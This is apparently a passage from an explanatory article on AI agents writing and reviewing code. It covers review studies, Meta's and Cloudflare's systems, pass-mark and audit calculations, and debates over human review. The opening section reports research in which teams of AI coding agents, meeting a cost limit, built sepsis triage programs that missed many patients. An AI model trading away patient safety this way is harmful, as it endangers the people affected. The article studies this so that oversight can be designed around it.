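In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible on the test data. The researchers used the share of cases caught as a safety score, to measure how far the agents had sacrificed safety to save money.

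A single agent wrote the whole program, while the team had a manager and eight coders who each wrote one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other models. The size of a model's gap on one task was a poor guide to its gap on another. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, when the task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation.

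Peer review didn't reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. Coders had to keep revising until the reviewer approved. Instructions to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably close the gap either, nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for it.

Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a safety specification written by the manager.

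To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts from the sepsis task. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it would miss patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24.1 points higher on safety than the team, but the difference fell to 3.9 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The same adjustment reduced the safety lead's 26.4-point improvement to 6.4 points.

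This supports their explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for another agent. It isn't proof, because the researchers didn't control which teams tested their programs, and Sonnet had each run's final score when it labelled the transcripts. The pattern was also weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

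Specialist agents could leave a similar gap. In the web shop, the security agent might find no leaked addresses, the testing agent might confirm that the new test passes, and the readability agent might approve the code. None of them would have checked whether the label printer can still read the export.

### Choosing reviewers that add something

Extra agents are more likely to help when they repeat the search for problems than when they divide it up. GitHub's reviewers all search the same pull request independently, so one may find a bug that another overlooks. The coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' study, however, each had their own part to finish, and Hydra's agents each had their own topic. If a team does divide the search, the safety-lead result suggests making one agent responsible for running the whole change and allowing it to add its own findings.

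Another review is only worthwhile if it finds bugs that earlier ones missed. A team can test this on old pull requests with known bugs. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 of 50 bugs. A second run of A also finds 30, but only 5 of them are new. Reviewer B finds only 22, but 9 of them are new. Although B finds fewer bugs overall, adding it is better than running A again, as long as it doesn't cost more or raise many more false alarms.

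## Does agent review make the merged code more trustworthy?

Teams add reviewing agents to have fewer serious bugs in the code they merge. Finding more bugs during review achieves that only if somebody fixes them properly and people don't become less careful because an agent has already looked. Most studies count something easier to measure. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

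| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | How often an agent comments, and on what | Whether the comments are right |
| Comments acted on | Whether developers thought a comment deserved a change | Whether the change improved the code |
| Bugs that past reviews missed | Whether an agent can find what people overlooked | How many false alarms it raises, and whether developers would heed its warnings |
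| Bugs that reach users, in a controlled comparison | Whether agent review prevents harm | Which part of the process made the difference |

The number of comments a review agent posts tells us very little about whether the merged code is trustworthy. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that CodeRabbit labelled 49% of its comments on Copilot's pull requests as potential issues. This may be because Copilot's code had many bugs or because CodeRabbit raised many false alarms.

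### Why an accepted comment can be wrong

A comment that leads to a change is better evidence, because a developer has read it and acted on it. But the developer can be wrong too. Suppose an agent warns that the web shop's export will crash on an order without a customer name. This can't happen because the order form requires a name, but the developer adds a check anyway, since that takes less time than arguing. A study would count the comment as accepted. An author agent might comply even more readily.

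Developers can also leave the code unchanged after a correct comment, for instance when they plan to rewrite the function next week. The share of comments they act on could therefore be higher or lower than the reviewer's precision. The same applies to OpenAI's finding that authors changed the code after 46% of comments on Codex's pull requests.

### How developers respond

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit in 239 public projects between September 2023 and September 2025. They sorted 297 cases by hand, found that GPT-5.1's labels mostly agreed with theirs (kappa 0.74), and had it sort the rest. Of the 31,073 comments that received a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

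In 42% of rejections, the comment was technically right, but the developer had deliberately chosen a simpler solution or preferred another approach. One developer, for example, didn't want error handling in a prototype. The other 58% of rejected comments were invalid, and most of those were false alarms. In one case, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that loads pages of questions, but the server already controlled when the loading stopped. False alarms made up about 24% of all comments with replies. Comments about whether the code works were invalid more often than comments about maintainability (35% compared with 25%).

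However, the study is much better evidence of why developers reject comments than of how often they do, because only about 9% of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments received a reply. Developers who disagree with a comment have a reason to explain why, while those who agree may simply fix the code. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3%, if developers ignored every comment they didn't answer, to 94%, if they fixed the code each time.

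Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, avoided this problem by looking at the code instead of the replies. They went through 300 public projects and collected suggestions that included replacement code. A suggestion counted as adopted if a later edit changed the same line, brought the code closer to the suggestion than to the original, and survived into the merged version.

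Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people. The number of adopted suggestions was therefore almost equal, at roughly 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people, but developers didn't use around 73,000 of the agents' suggestions.

The adoption rate understates how often the agents found a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24% the developer fixed the problem another way. Human reviewers may also have more leverage, because they can often withhold approval until the author follows their advice.

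Adopted AI suggestions made the code slightly more complex on average, while adopted human suggestions made it slightly simpler. AI suggestions also added more code, about a quarter of a line on average compared with a tenth of a line for human ones. These differences are tiny and aren't necessarily bad. The complexity measure counts the possible paths through a program, so a useful new check for a missing value would raise it.

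The study has little data on agents reviewing other agents' code. Only 928 of its 278,790 review conversations began with an agent commenting on agent-written code, and in 94% of those the same agent wrote the code and commented on it.

### Atlassian's RovoDev

The gap between agents and people was much smaller at Atlassian, a software company that built its own reviewer, RovoDev, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of use that produced over 54,000 comments. In the last week measured, in July 2025, developers changed the code after 38.7% of RovoDev's comments and 44.45% of human ones.

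RovoDev's rate is probably high partly because Atlassian designed the tool to raise it. The researchers trained a small model on more than 50,000 earlier comments to predict which ones would lead to a change, and RovoDev posts only the comments that pass this filter. The filter may favour comments that are easy to act on, whether or not they matter. One engineer said a suggestion was incorrect but still good, because it drew attention to something that needed an explanatory note in the code. If the engineer added the note, the study could have counted an incorrect comment as a success.

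Pull requests with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, compared with 20.73 hours for those without, and received 36% fewer human comments (2.87 compared with 4.45). Atlassian didn't assign pull requests to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study therefore also compared the 52 weeks before the tool's wide release with the 24 weeks after it. Completion times and human comments both fell, although other changes at Atlassian around then could have contributed. The study didn't measure bugs in the merged code.

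Faster reviews aren't guaranteed either. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an industry study of another AI reviewer, found that the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Developers acted on about 74% of the tool's comments, nearly twice RovoDev's rate, but they also reported faulty reviews and unnecessary corrections.

### Bugs that people missed

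A stronger test is to give an agent old pull requests that people approved but that later turned out to contain bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* did this with public projects, tracing reported bugs and their fixes back through each project's history to the pull requests that introduced the bugs. Agents reviewed those pull requests without internet access, later versions of the code or any hint that they contained bugs.

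The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 64.2% of these cases, so agents can find most of the bugs that people miss. It did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, finding 79.6%. The roughly 20% it missed are a reason to keep the human reviewers.

Performance was up to 25.5% lower on private code from a large company than on public code. The researchers attribute part of the drop to bugs that require more knowledge of the project. Memorisation could also explain some of it, since a model may have seen a public project's bug reports in training. Every pull request in the test contained a known bug, so the test couldn't measure how often the agents would raise false alarms on sound code.

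Anthropic ran a similar test on its own code, where a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic article, reports that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, which went on to cause real trouble, so catching a third of them matters more than finding a third of ordinary review comments.

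The article doesn't give the number of bugs, explain how Anthropic decided that a comment had identified one, or report false alarms. A reviewer that objected to every change would catch all the bugs in a retrospective like this.

Real reviewers can come close to that extreme. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. Automatic checks stopped some of the defects, and 47 reached the AI reviewer. Depending on the model, the reviewer rejected 31 to 46 of those defects and 0 to 40 of the sound changes. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which rejected the most of both, with 46 defects (98%) and 40 sound changes (58%). A test containing only defects would not have revealed the wrongly rejected changes. In two of the 46 correct rejections, the reviewer objected to something other than the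 planted defect, so a retrospective also needs to check the reason for each warning.

Anthropic's figure also holds only if engineers would have acted on the warnings. In GitHub's live tests, developers fixed 60% to 76% of critical findings. At those rates, warnings about a third of the bugs would have prevented 20% to 25% of all the bugs. Engineers might have acted on more of the warnings if the dangers were obvious, or on fewer if the warnings were mixed in with dozens of false alarms.

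A retrospective on escaped bugs tests an agent only as an addition to human review. Bugs that engineers caught before release never caused an incident, so they aren't in Anthropic's sample. An agent that replaced the engineers might have missed many of them.

The same article reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, and the article doesn't report how often its verdicts match people's. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. A session with a bug that neither the user nor the judge detected could still count, so the 76% doesn't measure the share of sessions that produced sound code.

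### Do people check less carefully?

Agent review could make merged code worse if people relied on it too much. Suppose an agent finds a share a of the bugs, and people find a share h of those it misses. If developers fix everything that either one finds, then:

share of bugs caught = a + (1 − a) × h

Suppose people working alone catch half the bugs, and the agent catches a third. If people stay just as careful, the two together catch 67%. If the agent's review makes people half as likely to find a bug it missed, the total falls back to 50%, and if they become any less careful than that, the team catches fewer bugs than it did without the agent. An agent that catches 60% would improve on the original 50% even if people stopped looking for bugs.

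The risk is greatest when the agent makes no comments, as in 29% of Copilot's reviews. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, one practitioner warned that reviewers may assume the bot would have caught any other issue. This worry is plausible, but few studies seem to have directly measured how an AI review without comments affects people.

The closest evidence is a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and the rest from a review that named every planted problem and was presented to them as AI-generated.

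Developers given a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly concentrated on the lines it pointed to. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but not a larger number of serious ones. This suggests that code without an AI comment may get less attention, which is part of the worry about clean reviews. But these developers always had some comments to follow up, so the result doesn't show whether they would read the whole program as usual or skim it when there are none.

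The developers in the experiment were also cautious enough to check each comment against the code, so even a complete list of the problems saved them no time. But they knew that researchers were recording them, and a busy reviewer with 20 pull requests waiting might be less careful.

The drop in human comments at Atlassian could be a sign of over-reliance on RovoDev, with people reading less closely. Developers may instead have fixed problems before anyone else looked at their code. RovoDev may also have already raised the points people would have made, which would be a benefit, but in a test on 1,468 past pull requests, it made a comment matching a human reviewer's in only 7% of them. Comment counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

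People may also be less critical of code because an agent wrote it. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in popular Python projects. To measure redundancy, they used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that have similar purposes. They compared every new function with the existing ones and scored each pull request by its closest match. The average score was 0.287 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people. Duplicated logic is risky because a developer may later fix a bug in one copy and overlook the other.

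Despite this, human reviewers' comments on agent-written changes expressed less anger and disgust and were more often neutral or joyful. Huang and colleagues suggest that reviewers are less careful because the code looks plausible.

They didn't measure vigilance, however, and there are simpler explanations for the tone. People may not bother getting angry at a program, and instructions to a bot tend to be neutral. The emotion classifier was trained on general English and could misread technical remarks. It also detected more sadness in comments on agents' work, which doesn't fit the idea that reviewers simply approved of it.

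The redundancy result comes from one project, while the comments come from many, so the study doesn't show that reviewers overlooked the duplicates it found. The averages are also surprisingly low for the closest match in a whole project. Pull requests that added no functions may have scored zero, in which case part of the gap could arise because agents add new functions more often.

### After the merge

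Few published studies seem to check whether reviewed code later fails. METR's maintainers judged whether changes were fit to merge, and GitHub's live tests tracked whether developers fixed the findings, but neither measured later bugs.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a Meta system that can merge low-risk changes without human review. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, a separate model predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident, and an LLM reviews the code. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted (undid) the reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

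Those are impressive figures, but RADAR handles changes that Meta already expects to be safe, so selection could account for most of the difference in incidents. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents and the other 90% cause 40%. In that example, a change from the riskiest group would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one from the rest, even if nobody reviewed either ((60/10) / (40/90)). RADAR's limits are often much stricter than excluding the riskiest 10%. By default, human-written changes qualify only if they are among the safest 5%.

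The figures don't isolate the LLM reviewer's effect either. Changes from some pre-approved scripts skip that reviewer. RADAR also didn't merge about 38% of the changes it reviewed, and it sends changes that fail a check to people, so human review may have contributed to the low rates.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Comparing incidents before and after, especially among the newly eligible changes, would give better evidence of how RADAR performs on riskier work. Adams and colleagues describe safety as stable but report only combined rates for all 535,290 changes, so readers can't make that comparison.

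A randomised trial would deal with the selection problem. Meta already runs such trials on its review tools. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes one that compared reviews with and without patches written by GPT-4o. Reviews took longer with the patches, and Meta didn't extend that version to more engineers. Trials like this are useful because a feature that seems helpful can slow people down.

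For escaped bugs, a company could keep its usual human review and randomly choose which pull requests also get an agent's review. It would then compare reverts and incidents over the following months. The number of pull requests needed in each group is roughly:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average failure rate across the two groups, and d is the difference to detect. This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial would need about 11,000 pull requests in each group to detect a drop in reverts from 2% to 1.5%, and about 224,000 in each group to detect a drop in incidents from 1 to 0.75 per 1,000. A small team couldn't run the incident trial, but the largest companies have enough pull requests, since GitHub's live experiments included 1.4 million.

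## How should grades decide what gets merged?

The simplest policy is to set a pass mark, merge every pull request that reaches it and send the rest to a person. Suppose a team has 1,000 pull requests and would regret merging 200 of them. Its evaluator agent grades 60% of these bad pull requests below the pass mark, along with 10% of the 800 good ones. A person then reviews 200 pull requests, of which 120 (60%) are bad. The team merges the other 800, of which 80 (10%) are bad.

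If b is the share of changes that are bad, r the share of bad changes the evaluator flags and f the share of good changes it flags, then:

share of passed changes that are bad = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

A stricter pass mark would catch more bad changes but also send more good ones to human reviewers. Suppose it raises the share of bad changes flagged from 60% to 80%, and the share of good ones from 10% to 30%. Because both rates rise by 20 points, people would have 200 more changes to review per 1,000, regardless of how many are bad. The number of extra bad changes they find would depend on how many of the 1,000 are bad.

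| Bad changes per 1,000 | Share of flagged changes that are bad | Share of passed changes that are bad | Extra reviews per extra bad change caught by the stricter mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 0.9% | 50 |
| 50 | 24% | 2.3% | 20 |
| 200 | 60% | 10% | 5 |
| 500 | 86% | 31% | 2 |

If a human review takes half an hour and always catches a bad change, the stricter mark takes 25 hours of review per bad change caught when 20 in 1,000 changes are bad, but only one hour when 500 are. A team that loses an eight-hour day to each bad merge should use the stricter mark if 200 or more in 1,000 changes are bad, and the looser one if 50 or fewer are. A payments team that loses two working weeks to each bad merge should use the stricter mark in all four cases.

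Two teams using the same evaluator may therefore need different pass marks. A team may also need to change its pass mark when a new author agent writes better or worse code.

### Cheap checks first

Deterministic checks, which give the same answer every time, should run before any model reviews the change. They include type checks, tests, the build and linters (programs that look for breaches of coding rules). *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a workflow in which the author agent must fix any failures in these checks before other agents use time and tokens on a review. Cloudflare's engineers complained about waiting a couple of minutes for the AI reviewer, so the company built linters that report breaches of program-verifiable rules in milliseconds (Reimann, *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*).

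Reviewers are also poor at mechanical checks. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026), Claude turned 20 months of one open-source team's review comments into 57 checks. Agents then applied the checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests and found around 700 issues. The team's human and AI reviewers had raised 75% of the issues that needed judgement, but only 14% of the missing tests and 10% of the problems that an automatic script could catch. These figures are rough because the agents simulated the scripts instead of running them and could see the original reviews, but the gap is wide enough to support automating the mechanical checks.

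Agents review the pull request next and attach evidence to each finding, such as the command that crashed the program. In Bronsdon's workflow, a lead agent verifies the findings and reruns everything on the exact version that will merge, since a fix for one problem may cause another. Limiting the number of rounds is also sensible, because repeated revision makes a check less informative.

The grade then needs minimums that a good average can't override. Adams and colleagues describe such minimums in Meta's RADAR, which merges some low-risk changes without human review. Its LLM reviewer can accept a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every edit belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. A single sign of risk, such as a suspected logic error, sends the change to a person.

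The last step is human review, set by risk. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, suggests considering how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. For the web shop, the whole policy might be:

| Result | Change to the help page | Change to payments or customer data |
|---|---|---|
| A deterministic check fails | Return to the author agent | Return to the author agent |
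| Correctness or security is below the minimum | Return to the author agent | Return to the author agent |
| Minimums met, but a warning is unresolved | A person decides on the warning | A person reads the whole change |
| Minimums met, with no warnings | Merge, and audit a sample | A person reads the whole change |

The order-export fix handles customers' addresses, so a person would read it even if the evaluator gave it a 5.

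### Cloudflare's system

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the company's rules for turning findings into merge decisions. Its system runs on GitLab, a code-hosting service that calls pull requests "merge requests". The system ignores generated files and other clutter in the diff, then chooses how many agents to use, based mainly on the diff's size.

| Tier | Changes included | Agents | Reviews in 30 days | Average cost |
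|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines and 20 files | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines and 20 files | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any security-sensitive file | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

Size is only a rough guide to risk. A one-line edit to a shop's tax rate could overcharge every customer, but these rules would put it in the trivial tier unless the file's name suggested security.

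A full review uses up to seven specialist agents, covering code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, company standards and the project's instructions for AI agents. Each agent's prompt lists things to ignore. For example, the security agent must not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The agents label a finding critical if it would cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it, a warning if it poses a concrete risk, and a suggestion if it only proposes an improvement.

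A coordinator running on a stronger model then merges duplicates, reassesses severity and drops findings that are speculative or wrong, reading the source code when it is unsure. The remaining findings determine the decision:

| Remaining findings | Decision |
|---|---|
| None, or only suggestions | Approve |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier AI approval |
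| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Block the merge |

The rules deliberately favour approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't block it. But a critical finding prevents approval, however good the rest of the change is. For an urgent fix, a human reviewer can comment "break glass" to force an approval.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, while the median wait for a first human review had often been hours. Reviews cost an average of $1.19, or about $3.25 per merge request including repeat reviews, for a total of roughly $156,000 for the month. According to Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026), the cost per run later doubled before the company reduced its bill by reusing stored prompts and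 sending work to suitable models.

Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is proudest of this figure, but it doesn't measure how often the system was wrong. Most merge requests probably had no block to override. If the system had blocked 5% of merge requests, 288 overrides would equal about 12% of the blocks. Engineers can also use the command during an outage at an AI provider, so some overrides may not have been responses to a wrong finding. And engineers may comply with some blocks they think are wrong.

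Cloudflare says its security agent has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but its own breakdown shows 6,460 critical findings among the code-quality agent's 74,898, or 8.6%. The company doesn't report how many critical findings were correct, so it's hard to tell whether the code-quality agent finds more serious bugs or overstates severity more often.

The way the system handles replies may also leave a loophole. If a developer answers a finding with "won't fix", the next review treats it as resolved. That is reasonable when the developer has thought about the problem, but a team whose author agents can post replies would need to let only people dismiss findings this way, at least critical ones.

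Cloudflare doesn't present the system as a replacement for human review. The company lists several tasks the system is weak at, including judging whether a design is heading in the right direction, checking that every program affected by a change still works, and finding bugs that depend on precise timing.

Its rollout of company standards is a good model for deciding which rules should block merges. At first, the reviewer only gives advice based on a new standard. After a separate decision to enforce the standard, the reviewer can withhold approval from a change that breaks one of its mandatory requirements. This gives engineers time to object to a bad rule before it can block their work. Reimann reports that the reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 departures from the standards and withheld approval because of almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%.

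### What an audit can prove

A team can find bad changes that an evaluator missed by having people thoroughly review a random sample of the changes it passed. Override rates don't show these mistakes, because nobody needs to override an approval. Mixing in some flagged changes and hiding all the grades would keep the reviewers from assuming that every change is fine.

Suppose the auditors find no bad changes in a sample of n. If a share p of all passed changes are bad, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

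p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 300 passed changes finds no bad ones, p is 0.00994, so the rate of bad changes among all passed changes is below about 1% with 95% confidence. One bad change in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to 2.1%. In the opening example, 10% of the changes the evaluator passes are bad, so a sample of 300 would contain about 30 bad changes on average.

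A limit of 1% may still be too high, because it allows for nearly 100 bad changes a month at a company that merges 10,000. Getting the limit down to 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 changes and finding no bad ones, which takes 1,500 hours at half an hour each. Sampling is a weak safeguard against rare but disastrous failures, so it makes more sense to read every change in the riskiest code.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every bad change. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 puts the true rate below about 2%. An audit applies only to the kind of work it sampled, so a clean result for help pages is no evidence about payments. A team that sampled 25 changes a week would reach 300 in 12 weeks, but it would have to start again if it replaced the evaluator during that time.

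Meta uses a related test before RADAR can merge changes made with a particular set of AI instructions, such as a prompt for removing unused code. Over the previous 60 days, changes made with those instructions must have caused no production incidents and had low rates of reverts and human rejections. If the instructions produced ten changes a day, having no incidents among the 600 changes would put the incident rate below about 0.5%, or five per 1,000. The test can therefore exclude clearly dangerous instructions, but it can't confirm that the rest are very safe, with a rate of one per 1,000 for example.

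Auditors also have to agree on what counts as bad. Of the issues in Cate's audit, 71% had never come up in review. Claude traced 345 of these missed issues to see whether a bug fix or revert later touched the same lines. This had happened for 20, compared with about 17 expected for similar new code, a difference that could easily be chance. The follow-up lasted only 2 to 42 days and couldn't measure whether the code had become harder to maintain. Still, the result is a reason not to count every broken guideline as a bad merge, since doing so would push the team towards a stricter pass mark without preventing many bugs.

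### Planted defects and old cases

When bad changes are rare, random audits find few of them. Planting known defects in realistic changes is a quicker way to test whether an evaluator still catches them. If it catches 30 of 50, its recall on defects of that kind is probably between 46% and 72%. The test also needs changes without defects, to measure false alarms, and it has to run where the planted bugs can't be merged.

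A team's own escaped bugs make better test cases than invented ones, because somebody actually missed them. The author agent's model shouldn't be the only source of planted defects, because the defects it plants might not cover its own blind spots.

The team can also check a model update by having the old and new evaluators grade old pull requests with settled verdicts. Suppose they disagree on 16 of 200 cases, with the new evaluator correcting 4 old mistakes and making 12 new ones. If corrections and new mistakes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. That is a good reason to test more cases before letting the new model approve merges, though it isn't conclusive evidence that the new model is worse. Running the old model twice would show how many verdicts change without any update.

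The overall score alone could hide a serious problem. An update might raise the total score by catching ten more naming mistakes, even though it misses two more security flaws. The team should also keep adding recent private cases, which a new model is unlikely to have memorised.

Model changes aren't always planned. Cloudflare's review system can switch to an older version of a model when the current one is overloaded, and staff can redirect reviews away from an entire provider within seconds. This keeps reviews running, but a pass from the replacement may be less reliable. If a team records which model produced each grade, it can audit each model's grades separately. It should also regrade the old cases with each fallback model before relying on that model.

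### Should anyone still read the code?

Bronsdon argues that most engineers should stop reading code. People define the task and its limits, agents write and verify the change, and a model from another family reviews it. A person steps in for exceptions and judgement calls. The strongest argument for this is that people can't read fast enough to keep up with the growth in code. At Meta, where AI agents drove most of the growth, the amount of code in each change that people merged rose by 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer.

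Human reviewers also let many problems through. In Cate's audit, individual reviewers raised between 0% and 38% of the issues in the pull requests they reviewed, with a median of around 20%. In 65 cases, a reviewer flagged a problem in one pull request and let the same problem through in another. Many of these issues were minor, so the figures don't measure how well people catch serious bugs. Bronsdon gives no figures for escaped bugs, and he still wants people to read changes to critical infrastructure and code that could endanger lives.

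Danjou's *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee* keeps a larger role for people. Several agents look for faults in each change from different angles, such as missing error handling. Danjou doesn't trust any one of them, since they share a base model, but using several makes it more likely that at least one will notice a real problem. He relies on deterministic checks that he has written and read himself, then makes a final pass to see whether the change fits what the company knows but has never written down.

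The web shop's unwritten rule about phoning customers who gave no address is an example of this knowledge. Danjou treats human comments on a pull request as a sign that it involves such knowledge, but that sign will weaken if his colleagues also stop reading changes. He also admits that he can't prove his agents catch more than he would alone.

Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, argues that the developer who submits a change is responsible for it, however much of it an agent wrote. The developer doesn't need to know every line, but must understand the change's behaviour, risks and effects on public interfaces. Before opening the pull request, the developer should use agents to find bugs, then write a description that asks colleagues specific questions, such as whether a new default setting could cause a failure they have seen before. If there is nothing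 to ask, a team with enough trust and good automatic checks can merge without further review.

This directs people's attention to decisions where their opinion matters, and it stops developers from passing unread code to a colleague. But developers can't ask about a risk they haven't noticed. The developer who fixed the export wouldn't ask about the label printer without knowing that it reads the same file. Bakker suggests that tools should detect changes to public interfaces, which would help in some of these cases.

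Those unnoticed risks are part of the case for having a person read every consequential change. A second reader may know about the printer, and agents still miss some bugs that people catch. Osmani also points out that teams used to learn how their systems fitted together by reading one another's changes, and that they will need this knowledge when something breaks and the agents can't fix it. He doesn't demand line-by-line reading everywhere, and he uses agents to sort incoming pull requests on his own projects.

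Osmani also cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams adopted more AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. These figures suggest that many teams stopped reading changes because they couldn't keep up, without deciding which ones were safe to leave unread. They don't show that skipping review caused the incidents, since the teams were also producing much more code.

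All four positions allow for human attention where mistakes would be serious, so much of the dispute is about what to do by default with ordinary changes. A team can settle this one area of its codebase at a time. It could start by having people read every change, then switch an area to sampling once an audit there finds that the share of passed changes that are bad is below a limit set in advance. If a later audit finds a share above the limit, people go back to reading every change in that area.
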